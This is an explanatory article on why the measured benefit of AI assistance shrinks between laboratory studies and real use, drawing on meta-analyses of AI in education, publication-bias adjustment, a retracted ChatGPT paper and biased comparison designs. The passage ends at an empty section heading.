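# Why the measured benefit of AI assistance shrinks between laboratory studies and real use

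## What uplift is, and two different reasons why it can shrink

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance, compared with how the same people would have performed without it. If a programmer fixes a bug in 70 minutes with a coding assistant and would have needed 100 minutes alone, the uplift is 30 minutes saved. Employers and schools consider estimates of uplift when deciding whether to buy AI tools, and AI companies and governments consider them when assessing whether a model would help an amateur build a weapon.

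Researchers often find large gains when they give people an AI system and a short task, but they usually find smaller gains when they tighten the design or follow people through their own jobs. Sometimes the large estimate was wrong. In other cases both estimates are correct because they measure different things.

### A contested word

Uplift is the effect that access to AI has on a stated outcome, rather than how well AI users perform. The outcome has to be stated because a tool can make an essay quicker to write but worse to read. Uplift can also be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run experiments that measure uplift. They keep the usual label, "human uplift study", but call it a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines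 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term, arguing that it makes improvement the expected result and so biases how researchers design and report their work. It prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. The objection is fair, but "uplift" is now the established term, and a definition that allows for negative uplift removes most of the problem.

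A harder problem is that institutions mean different things by "uplift". The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, described uplift evaluations as assessments of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with tools such as internet search. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, confine the term to non-experts and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They distinguish the help a model gives in creating a plan from scratch from the help it gives in revising an existing one. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. OpenAI has used the word for improvements from one model version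 to the next, without any human comparison.

Company safety policies often use "uplift" to define a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical level at which a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", relative to a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how much the model helps each person, how many people would try, and what would stop them. Anthropic has judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A claim about "uplift" may therefore describe the result of an experiment or an expert's opinion about the world. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that even when companies promise to track the same thing, they use incompatible tasks and criteria, so nobody can compare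 the results.

### How researchers measure uplift

A person can do a task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it, so researchers compare groups. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign each participant either to a group that gets the AI system or to a control arm that does not. Random assignment tends to even out skill, motivation and everything else that might affect the result, including things nobody thought to measure. The difference between the two groups' average results then estimates the average effect of access to the AI system. Because this is an average, it can be near zero even when some people gain a lot and others lose.

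Random assignment balances groups imperfectly, especially when they are small. Researchers express the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. A study with low power can easily fail to detect that a tool is useful or dangerous.

Uplift is measured against whatever the control arm is allowed to use. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources, and the other group had Claude as well. Those trials estimate what Claude adds to the internet, not what it adds to a library or a helpful chemist. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made the same point about programming, where people had automatic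 code completion long before they had AI assistants. The comparison also changes over time, since search engines now contain AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, cites Anthropic's attempt to keep the baseline fixed by limiting a control arm to "2023 level online resources".

The average benefit also depends on how many people use the tool they are offered. Suppose a firm offers an assistant to a random half of its staff, half of those people never open it, and the rest save 20% of their time. If everyone does similar work, the average saving across all who received the offer is 10%. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not people use it. A manager deciding whether to buy licences needs the 10% figure, while the 20% figure is more relevant to an employee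 who intends to use the tool every day.

Trials also differ in where the work comes from. In a set-task study, often called a lab study, researchers choose the task, which is usually short, and participants do it under controlled conditions. In a field trial, researchers randomise access to AI and people carry on with their own work or study in its normal setting. Longer, more natural trials give participants more chances to swap tips across the two groups or use a forbidden chatbot at home, and the AI company is more likely to update the model partway through. A short, supervised session avoids most of these problems, but the task may not resemble anyone's actual job.

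### One saving on several scales

Some shrinkage appears only because researchers switch scales. If a task in a hypothetical trial takes 100 minutes on average without AI and 70 with it, the AI group spends 30% less time. The same result can be reported as 43% faster, because the speed ratio, the old time divided by the new, is 100/70, or 1.43. The gap between the two figures widens as the gains grow. For example, 80% less time is five times the speed, or 400% faster.

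Researchers use the standardised mean difference to put minutes, exam marks and quality ratings on one scale. It is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. Hedges' *g* is a version with a correction for small samples. If individual times in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 50 minutes, the standardised difference is 30/50, or 0.6.

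The same tool might then be used in an office where the averages are the same but the tasks vary far more in length. Most take a few minutes and a few take a whole day, so the spread is 150 minutes.

| | Set tasks, spread of 50 | Office tasks, spread of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without AI | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time with AI | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Time saved | 30% | 30% |
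| Speed ratio | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| People needed in each group for 80% power | about 45 | about 400 |

The time saved here is the same in the office as in the laboratory, but it stands out less against the ordinary variation in the work. A reader who saw only the standardised differences might therefore conclude that two-thirds of the benefit had disappeared. The change matters a great deal to the researcher, who needs about nine times as many people to detect the effect, but very little to the firm. Conversely, a study that recruits people of similar ability and gives them near-identical tasks will produce a large standardised difference from a modest saving.

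When people either succeed or fail at a task, the usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If AI raises success from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 2. If it raises success from 40% to 50%, the ratio is 1.25, although in both cases ten more people per hundred succeed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the general form of this measure, performance with AI divided by performance without it, as the main number for dangerous capabilities. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they would treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible.

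They also argue that a ratio allows comparison across tasks and studies because it has no units. That seems to overstate how comparable ratios are. If a group already succeeds 60% of the time without AI, its ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if AI raises its success rate to 100%. A ratio of quality ratings also depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 is a doubling, but if the scale is renumbered from 0 to 4, the same rise is from 1 to 3, which is a tripling.

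### Pooling many studies

A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of many studies. The analyst converts the results to a common scale, often the standardised difference, and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A second-order meta-analysis pools many meta-analyses, or all the studies inside them. Pooling reduces random error, but it cannot correct a flaw that the studies share. It is also vulnerable to publication bias, the distortion that arises when studies with large or significant results are more likely to be published.

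An accurate pooled average can still be a poor guide to any one setting, because the effect itself may vary between settings. This variation, beyond what chance would produce, is called heterogeneity. Suppose a meta-analysis of AI tutoring finds an average standardised difference of 0.5, with a standard error (the uncertainty of that average) of 0.05, and that true effects vary between schools with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the average is narrow, from about 0.4 to 0.6, but the true effects in individual schools vary much more widely.

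The prediction interval is more useful to a head teacher because it gives the range in which the effect in a new school is likely to fall. It combines both sources of uncertainty. Its half-width is 1.96 × √(0.3² + 0.05²), or about 0.6, so it runs from −0.1 to 1.1. Hundreds more studies would make the estimate of the average more precise but leave this interval almost as wide. An effect of 0.1 in the new school would therefore be smaller than the average but consistent with the meta-analysis.

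### Correction and real difference

When a later study finds less uplift than an earlier one, the drop can be a correction or a real difference. It is a correction if both studies tried to measure the same quantity and the later one corrected the earlier one's error. The difference is real if both estimates were fairly accurate but the studies involved different people, tasks, outcomes or conditions.

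As an example of a correction, suppose a school lets pupils choose whether to use an AI tutor. At the end of term, the users score 12 points higher than the other pupils. But keen pupils signed up, and they were already 8 points ahead before the term began. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by who enters a study or stays in it. A randomised trial in the same school finds a gain of 4 points. The tutor never raised scores by 12 points, so the school should discard that figure.

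Uplift can shrink because real work differs from the task studied. Suppose a sound randomised study finds that translators draft a short letter in 60 minutes without AI and 30 minutes with it. At a legal translation bureau, a typical job takes ten hours, with five spent drafting and five spent checking terms with the client. AI halves the drafting time but doesn't change the checking time, so the job takes seven and a half hours. The saving is 50% in the study and 25% at the bureau, and both figures are correct. The 50% figure still applies to someone who drafts letters all day.

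Both reasons often apply at once. Suppose a laboratory study reports that AI cuts programming time by 50%, but it left out everyone in the AI group who gave up on the tool partway, and these were mostly slow finishers. Including them reduces the saving to 40%. A field trial with experienced staff who know their own code well then finds a saving of 15%. Of the 35-point drop, 10 points correct the laboratory's error and 25 reflect a real difference in the benefit. It is seldom possible to separate the two this clearly in published studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Repeat studies use new participants and often a new setting, so both reasons may contribute to the smaller effects.

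Paskov and colleagues sort the problems of uplift studies by three standard kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether a study has identified cause and effect within its own setting. If it hasn't, the result needs correcting. External validity is whether a sound result carries over to other people and places. If it doesn't, the difference is real. Construct validity is whether the measures and comparisons represent what the researchers mean by them, and a failure here can reflect either an error or a real difference. For example, a count of lines of code is a bad measure of a programmer's productivity even if the count is accurate, so whether the number was wrong depends partly on what the researchers claimed it measured.

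Even one person using one tool can have several correct uplifts. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents. Her old day's work now takes six hours, an uplift of 33% (8/6). She still works eight hours, though, and writes four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50% (12/8). The uplift in the value of her work lies between the two. It is 41% if value is the square root of documents times code changes, as METR supposes for illustration. If code changes instead took five hours each without AI, and AI made them five times faster, the uplifts would be 67% for the old day's work, 200% for the new day's work and 124% for value.

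*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind this ordering. Under some simplifying assumptions, the ordering holds for people who divide their time to get the most value from it, but METR concedes that it could reverse for people who misjudge where AI helps them. The highest of the three figures needs careful interpretation because it includes what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. For much the same reason, METR (2026) asked one question about gains in speed and another about gains in value in a separate survey of AI users.

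Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic involve both a correction and a real difference. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Under a standard economic model, a researcher's total output would then rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. But AI may write wordier code. If it needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the coding speedup falls from 8 to 4.4 and the rise in total output falls to a factor of about 2.1. This adjustment for wordiness is a correction, because the line count overstated the work done.

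Anthropic's own estimate, made in April 2026, was lower, putting the acceleration of its AI progress "well short of" a doubling. Progress at a laboratory depends on computing power as well as staff. Under a rough formula that Kwa borrows, researchers who produce 2.83 times as much speed up the laboratory's overall progress by a factor of only 1.77. The two figures measure different things, researchers' output and the pace of the whole laboratory, so the lower one does not correct an error in the higher one.

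## Selective publication: what syntheses of syntheses show about AI and learning

Dozens of meta-analyses report that students learn much more with AI. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,840 effect sizes from 67 of them. Each effect size is a standardised mean difference, and a single experiment can supply several. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated the average effect at 0.196, about a third of the unadjusted figure.

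An effect of 0.196 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The unadjusted average, which must have been close to 0.6, would move the same student to about the 72nd. Both calculations use the same students, tools and tests, and differ only in the allowance for missing results. If that allowance is about right, the drop corrects an overestimate of the benefit.

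### How selection inflates a published average

Suppose many teams test the same AI tutor, which has a true effect of 0.2. Each team randomly assigns 40 students to the tutor and 40 to ordinary study. Because students vary, the teams' estimates scatter around 0.2 with a standard error of about √(2/40), or 0.22. By convention, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means an estimate of 0.44 or more. That is over twice the true effect, and only about 14% of teams would get an estimate that high by chance.

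If journals publish only those results, the published average is the mean of a bell curve with everything below 0.44 cut off. That mean is 0.2 + 0.22 × φ(1.07) / [1 − Φ(1.07)], or about 0.55, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, Φ is the area to its left, and 1.07 is the distance from the true effect to the cut-off in standard errors. The average is this high even though every team honestly reported what it measured.

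Selective publication distorts the average much less when studies are larger. With 400 students in each group, the cut-off falls to 0.14, below the true effect, so most studies pass it and the published average is close to that effect.

| | 40 per group | 400 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Smallest significant estimate | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Share of studies with a significant positive result | 14% | 81% |
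| Published average if the true effect is 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Published average if the true effect is zero | 0.52 | 0.17 |

A tutor with no effect, tested on groups of 40, would still have an average published effect of 0.52. Someone who read only the published studies could hardly distinguish it from a tutor with a true effect of 0.2. More studies of the same size would make the published average more precise without correcting its bias.

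Selection is usually less strict in practice. If journals published every significant positive result and a quarter of the rest, the average from the small studies would be 0.31. But researchers also select before journals see the results. They may not write up a disappointing experiment, or may report whichever of several outcomes came out best. Some editors also signal what they want in their calls for papers. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, found that two-thirds of calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026).

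### How analysts estimate what is missing

Analysts can't read unpublished studies, but selection leaves traces in published ones. To find them, analysts can use a *selection model*, which tests for a jump in the number of results at the significance threshold. In 1,000 small trials of the tutor with a true effect of 0.2, about 143 would produce significant positive results. Under the less strict rule, all of those are published, along with about 214 of the other 857. Without selection, there should be roughly as many estimates just below the threshold of 0.44 as just above it, but the published record has four times as many just above.

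The model estimates that ratio along with the average effect. In this example, it would estimate that three-quarters of the non-significant studies are missing and would in effect count each published one four times. That brings the average back from 0.31 to 0.2.

This works only if the model correctly describes which results get published. A team that tries several analyses until one crosses the significance threshold has changed its result rather than withheld it, and reweighting the published studies can't recover the original number. The method also works poorly when almost no non-significant studies are published, because it then has very little to reweight.

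A second method uses the *funnel plot*, a graph of each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the average and large ones cluster near it, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Selective publication removes small studies with low estimates, so the remaining small studies show larger effects than the large ones. Analysts fit a line through the points and use it to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero, which an infinitely large study would have.

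The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the line. A straight line through the two published averages for the tutor, 0.55 and 0.22, reaches zero standard error at an effect of 0.07, well below the true 0.2. Using the square of the standard error instead gives 0.19, which is nearly right. For the useless tutor, the straight line correctly gives zero, while the squared version gives 0.13. A common procedure, PET-PEESE, therefore uses the straight line to test whether there is any effect. If there seems to be one, it takes the size from the squared version, so a mistake in the test also affects the final estimate.

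Funnel regressions can also remove real effects. A researcher with 30 students may supervise their use of a tutor closely for weeks, while in a district-wide programme many students hardly open it. The small study would then have a larger effect because its students actually used the tutor, but the regression would treat the difference as bias.

Analysts rarely know which model suits their data. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* (Bartoš et al., 2023) therefore averages over many models, giving more weight to those that better predict the observed results. Its method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), combines selection models with funnel regressions, and some of its models assume no bias or no effect. Bartoš and colleagues applied it to existing meta-analyses in psychology and concluded that more than half had overestimated the size of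 the effect. Averaging protects against relying on one bad model, but it doesn't help if every model in the set misrepresents how results were selected.

### The adjusted estimate for AI and learning

The 0.196 that Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues report is also an average over models. Its 95% credible interval, the range that contains the average effect with 95% probability if the models are sound, runs from 0.000 to 0.323. A lower end at exactly zero is typical of this kind of averaging, because the models without any effect put all their probability on zero, and the interval stops there if those models have more than 2.5% of the total weight. So the data don't rule out an average benefit of zero. The upper end is only a little over half of the unadjusted average, so even on a generous reading of the adjusted results, the usual headline figure is much too high.

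A cut of two-thirds is large but has a precedent. Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine*, made similar adjustments across four fields. The median effect fell by about the same proportion in economics, from 0.20 to 0.07. It fell from 0.24 to 0.13 in medicine, from 0.37 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.62 to 0.43 in environmental sciences.

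For comparison, Tamim and colleagues published a second-order meta-analysis in 2011 covering forty years of studies of computers in classrooms, and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. In that older literature, the better-conducted meta-analyses tended to report smaller averages. This fits the idea that weak methods inflate results, although the better reviews may also have covered different technologies. AI appears nearly twice as effective as those computers before adjustment and somewhat less effective after it, but the second comparison is unfair to AI unless the older figure is adjusted in the same way.

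The average is also a poor guide to any particular classroom. Bartoš and colleagues report a prediction interval for new settings of −1.521 to 1.908. This implies that the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.87, more than four times the average. If they follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten are negative. An effect at the top of the interval would move a student in the middle of the class above 97% of classmates, and one at the bottom would move the same student below about 94%.

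Few changes to teaching have such large effects, so much of this spread probably comes from the studies rather than from AI. The studies differ in what they measure and what they compare, and some contain clear mistakes. The interval means that the pooled studies can't give a head teacher a useful forecast, not that a chatbot might ruin or transform a school.

Bartoš and colleagues split the studies into subgroups to see who benefits, but found no feature that reliably went with a benefit, which makes the average of 0.2 less useful. They also found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. This is some evidence against the view that language models transformed learning straight away. It is weak evidence about current models, though, because even a sizeable improvement would be hard to see against so much variation,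 and studies from 2023 and 2024 used systems that are now long out of date.

Williamson, in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, quotes Bartoš and colleagues as saying that a positive effect is "a priori plausible" but that the evidence is "insufficiently diagnostic" to support recommendations. That seems right. The adjustment removes most of the reason to believe in a large general benefit, but it provides very little support for any other conclusion, including that AI doesn't help.

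### A retracted paper and an audit

The best-known of the positive meta-analyses has since been retracted. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published a synthesis of 51 ChatGPT studies in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Nature Portfolio journal. They reported a large effect on learning performance (0.867) and moderate effects (about 0.46) on students' perceptions of their learning and on higher-order thinking, and suggested that governments could promote ChatGPT in schools and universities. Readers had opened the paper 492,000 times by May 2026, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

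The underlying studies were small. GovTech reports that the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticized 33 of the 51 for having fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each group, an estimate has to reach about 0.47 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so selective publication could have produced a large average from a modest effect or from none. Tuomi also doubted that the early studies could be good. He told 404 Media, in *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and a year or more to publish, yet some of these had begun within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

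Three members of the team behind the 2026 synthesis, Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers, responded within a week with *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (2025), which reanalysed Wang and Fan's data and found that all three effects "greatly diminish" after adjustment. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics teaching, cites an adjusted effect of 0.37 from that reanalysis. An effect of 0.37 can still count as "no evidence" if the estimate is so uncertain that the data fit an effect of zero about as well.

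The reanalysis drew far less attention than the original paper, and the journal took almost a year to act. By then the complaints covered more than publication bias. According to The Hechinger Report, two Norwegian scholars had complained to the journal. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, a critique that called for editorial action, lists "numerous data extraction errors", inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The editor retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without describing them, and added that Wang and Fan had not replied to letters about the retraction.

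A bias adjustment can't correct errors of this kind. If a meta-analyst copies a result wrongly, a selection model still uses the wrong number. The 2025 reanalysis used the same dataset as the retracted paper, so its estimate of 0.37 could reflect the same errors. Second-order meta-analyses carry a similar risk when they use effect sizes from existing reviews without checking them against the original experiments.

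O'Neill's audit suggests that Wang and Fan's paper was not an isolated case. He counted 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, all with positive findings, and examined 14 in detail. Together, those 14 have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month, according to The Hechinger Report. In them he found statistically impossible numbers, references to papers that do not exist, and underlying studies that hadn't measured how much AI improved learning. Some of those studies had compared AI users with people who had received no teaching. Williamson quotes O'Neill as writing that "none sufficiently assessed publication bias, and all had severe heterogeneity".

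The audit doesn't show that the other 25 meta-analyses have the same faults, though Justin Reich, who directs a teaching research laboratory at MIT, says that all of them are flawed. The 39 positive results also aren't 39 independent confirmations, because meta-analyses on the same subject draw on many of the same experiments. If those experiments were selectively published, the meta-analyses will agree whether or not AI works.

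O'Neill has since begun his own meta-analysis. In 44 experiments that he considers well designed, the effects range from very helpful to very harmful, and his preliminary average is roughly zero. This is lower than 0.196 but at the bottom of the interval that Bartoš and colleagues report. O'Neill discards poor studies, so his result depends on his judgement of quality, whereas a statistical adjustment keeps them and depends on a model of selection. Because the two approaches have different weaknesses, the small average from both is better evidence than either result alone.

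Other researchers think nobody should calculate such an average yet. Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, said at the webinar where O'Neill presented his audit that pooling every use of AI in education was "crazy". She compared it to asking whether mathematics teaching works, which depends on how it is taught. Susanna Loeb's team at Stanford University has collected almost 900 studies of AI in education, but she judged only 20 good enough for a recent summary of the evidence. The team has since found 32 more, and she still thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis that would be useful to schools.

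### The mathematics studies

Strohmaier and colleagues ask a narrower question and reach a more favourable answer. They run a living meta-analysis, searching for new studies every two months and publishing a revised estimate. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants. Each study compared the mathematics performance of students who had generative AI in their lessons with that of students who did not. The average effect is 0.52, with a credible interval from 0.32 to 0.72.

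They then applied RoBMA to the same studies, and the average barely changed, to 0.50. The analysis lowers the probability that selection has distorted the results from an assumed 50% to 27%, which is weak evidence against bias. The adjusted interval, 0.00 to 0.72, is much wider than the original. The analysis gives a 96% probability that there is some average effect, but the remaining 4%, which belongs to models with no effect, is enough to pull the lower end of the interval down to zero.

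This estimate deserves more weight than the broad ones. When Strohmaier and colleagues find implausible statistics or references to nonexistent papers in a study, they ask its authors for an explanation and exclude the study if nobody replies. They also correct themselves publicly. Between September and November they dropped one study whose control group they had misclassified and another that had reused a different team's data without acknowledgement. After these removals and the addition of five new studies, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

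However, their rules exclude dissertations, reports and other work that wasn't peer reviewed, which is where many disappointing results end up. With only 37 studies, a test for publication bias can easily miss it.

A related synthesis shows how much an estimated effect can depend on the method of adjusting for publication bias. *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education* (Boolzen, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) covered science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The preprint reported an effect of 0.739 from 33 studies. The funnel plot was lopsided, but a "fail-safe" test suggested that the result was robust. Strohmaier and colleagues cite an effect of 0.076 from the published version, after adjustment for publication bias.

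Fail-safe tests are easy to pass. The classic version estimates how many hidden studies with an average effect of zero would make the pooled result non-significant. For 30 published studies of the useless tutor, with 40 students per group, the estimate would be about 1,800. But selection would have hidden only about 1,170 studies, and those would be enough to cancel out the published effect. The estimate is too high because it assumes that the hidden results average zero, when removing the significant positive results leaves an average slightly below zero.

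The mathematics result is compatible with the broad synthesis, because effects as varied as those in the 1,840 could easily include a group of studies averaging 0.5. Mathematics may suit AI tutoring, or the screening may have removed bad studies that distort the larger pool. But the effects in mathematics also vary a lot. Given the variation between studies that Strohmaier and colleagues report, the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 1.4.

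Strohmaier and colleagues find features that go with larger effects, whereas Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues do not. The average effect is 0.68 where AI supplemented ordinary teaching and 0.09 where it replaced the teacher. It is 0.39 for one hour of use and rises by 0.14 each time the hours double. These patterns are plausible, but the figure for replacing teachers comes from only four studies. Strohmaier and colleagues also tested each feature separately, so the apparent benefit of longer use might reflect some other difference between the longer and shorter programmes.

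Individual studies can be flawed even without publication bias. In 17 of the 37 studies, researchers didn't assign students or classes at random, so the AI group may have been ahead for other reasons. The 12 trials that randomised individual students give an average effect of 0.35, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.67. That interval includes both the 0.52 from all the mathematics studies and the 0.196 from the broad synthesis.

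## Comparison groups and tests that favour the tool

Even if journals published every study, some would still exaggerate the benefit of AI because of their design. The control group may get less teaching, time or attention than the AI group, or the final test may cover little besides what the tool does.

### Control arms that get less

Suppose one class writes essays with ChatGPT, which comments on every draft, while another class writes the same essays and gets no comments. If the first class improves more, the reason may be the feedback, which a teacher could also have given. Writing about earlier technologies, Clark argued in 1983 that gains credited to a new medium often come from the teaching methods introduced with it. Kozma replied in 1991 that media have capabilities of their own, which can help students when teachers combine them with suitable methods.

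Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, checked how well experiments with ChatGPT separate the two. They examined the studies behind Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found an average effect of 0.70, and Wang and Fan's retracted one. For each comparison, they asked whether both groups had the same kinds of teaching, the same practice on material like the final test, and the same amount of time to learn. They applied the first condition leniently, counting any feedback in the control group as a match for feedback from ChatGPT.

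| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Same teaching methods in both groups | 11 | 4 |
| Different teaching methods | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information about methods | 33 | 25 |
| Clearly met all three conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Clearly failed at least one condition | 20 | 17 |
| AI group could use ChatGPT in the final test | 7 | 8 |

The two columns overlap, because 31 articles appear in both meta-analyses. Where teaching methods differed, the difference favoured ChatGPT in 18 of 19 cases in the first set and 16 of 17 in the second. Missing information was an even more common problem, as 20 of the 63 control arms in the first set had no description beyond a label such as "traditional instruction". If every unclear case is counted as fair, 43 of the 63 comparisons are fair, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 68%.

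In the first set, 41 comparisons tested learning directly and without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of them. Only one of those 27 clearly met all three conditions, and none of the nine comparisons that found no significant difference did. The counts therefore don't show that unfair comparisons produced the positive results. But because so few comparisons clearly met the conditions, nobody can tell from these studies how much of the average gain came from ChatGPT itself.

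Whether an unequal control arm is a mistake depends on the claim. A school whose teachers can't comment on every draft may want to know what ChatGPT and its feedback would add to current teaching, and the unequal comparison answers that question. Lawson and colleagues accept such designs if researchers attribute the gain to the whole package. The result becomes an overestimate when someone attributes it to AI alone, or when a school that already gives good feedback expects the same gain. Equal study time can also hide a benefit, because if a tool teaches the same material in half the time, the comparison doesn't count the time saved.

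Research on older technology shows how much the comparison can matter. Sailer, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning activities in technology-enhanced learning*, reviewed 28 meta-analyses of digital technology in higher education, one of which covered intelligent tutoring systems, programs that guide students through problems with hints and feedback. The average effect was 0.82 compared with studying alone, 0.50 compared with reading a text and 0.38 compared with ordinary classes. Compared with a human tutor it was −0.25, although that figure comes from three studies and is compatible with no difference. The effect was smaller where the comparison group had more help, though the programs and subjects varied too.

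Sailer and colleagues then sorted the effects by what the technology changed, and pooled 25 of them in a second-order meta-analysis. When technology replaced a teaching activity and students did the same work with the same support, the average effect was 0.01. When the activity stayed the same but the technology added support, such as automatic feedback, it was 0.46. The effect was 0.15 for a modest change in activity, such as answering multiple-choice questions during a lecture instead of only listening, and 0.85 for a larger change, from listening or routine exercises to solving problems or creating something.

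The overall average effect was only 0.03, mainly because the most precise estimate, which gets the most weight in the pooling, compared distance courses with classroom courses and found an effect of 0.01. The average mostly reflects like-for-like replacement, so a university would be mistaken to read it as the likely effect of any new technology.

Sailer and colleagues count extra feedback as one of the ways technology helps students learn. Lawson and colleagues would call the same feedback a confound if the control group got none. Both views are reasonable, because Sailer and colleagues are concerned with what happens when a university adopts the technology, and Lawson and colleagues with what it adds to equally good teaching. The categories have weaknesses. Coders assigned them from short descriptions in the meta-analyses, and nobody randomised students between categories. The underlying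 studies also end in 2021, before ChatGPT, which can offer feedback in subjects where older software could not.

### Tests built around the tool

Suppose an AI tutor drills pupils on 30 words from a syllabus of 600. Without the tutor, pupils know half the words in any part of the syllabus, and with it they know 80% of the 30 drilled words and still half of the rest. A test of those 30 words shows a gain of 30 percentage points, while a test that samples the whole syllabus shows a gain of 1.5 points. Either way, the average pupil has learned nine extra words. Tes' *The EEF view* uses the same kind of vocabulary test to illustrate how a study can produce a large effect.

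Researchers who write their own tests tend to report larger effects. In 2016, Cheung and Slavin examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, according to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. These features tend to occur together, so each comparison partly captures the others, and the three can't be multiplied to conclude that a small published study with its own test is inflated eightfold.

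According to EdCentral, a later analysis by Wolf and Harbatkin covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American repository of education research. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports that the analysis found a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations between researcher-made and independent tests within the same study. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the test, because differences between programmes can't easily explain a gap within one study. The gap is larger than the average effect of AI on learning that remained after Bartoš, Bujak and colleagues adjusted for publication bias, which was 0.196. Some of that 0.196 may well come from the choice of test, but the gap can't simply be subtracted from it because the pooled AI studies did not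 all use researcher-made tests.

Gilbert and Soland examined pupils' answers to individual questions in 32 randomised trials, covering 54 outcomes, to find out why effects are larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones. The average effect was 0.10 on independent tests and 0.14 higher on researcher-made ones. Effects were larger where a programme helped much more with some questions than with others, which could happen if a few questions suited it especially well. In one vocabulary trial, the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 standard deviations, against an average of about 0.5, though the programme reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. But allowing for this variation between questions reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12, so most of it remains unexplained.

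The evidence specific to generative AI is less clear. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between types of measurement tool. This is some evidence against a large gap, but the type of measurement tool is not the same as who wrote the test.

### Large trials with independent tests

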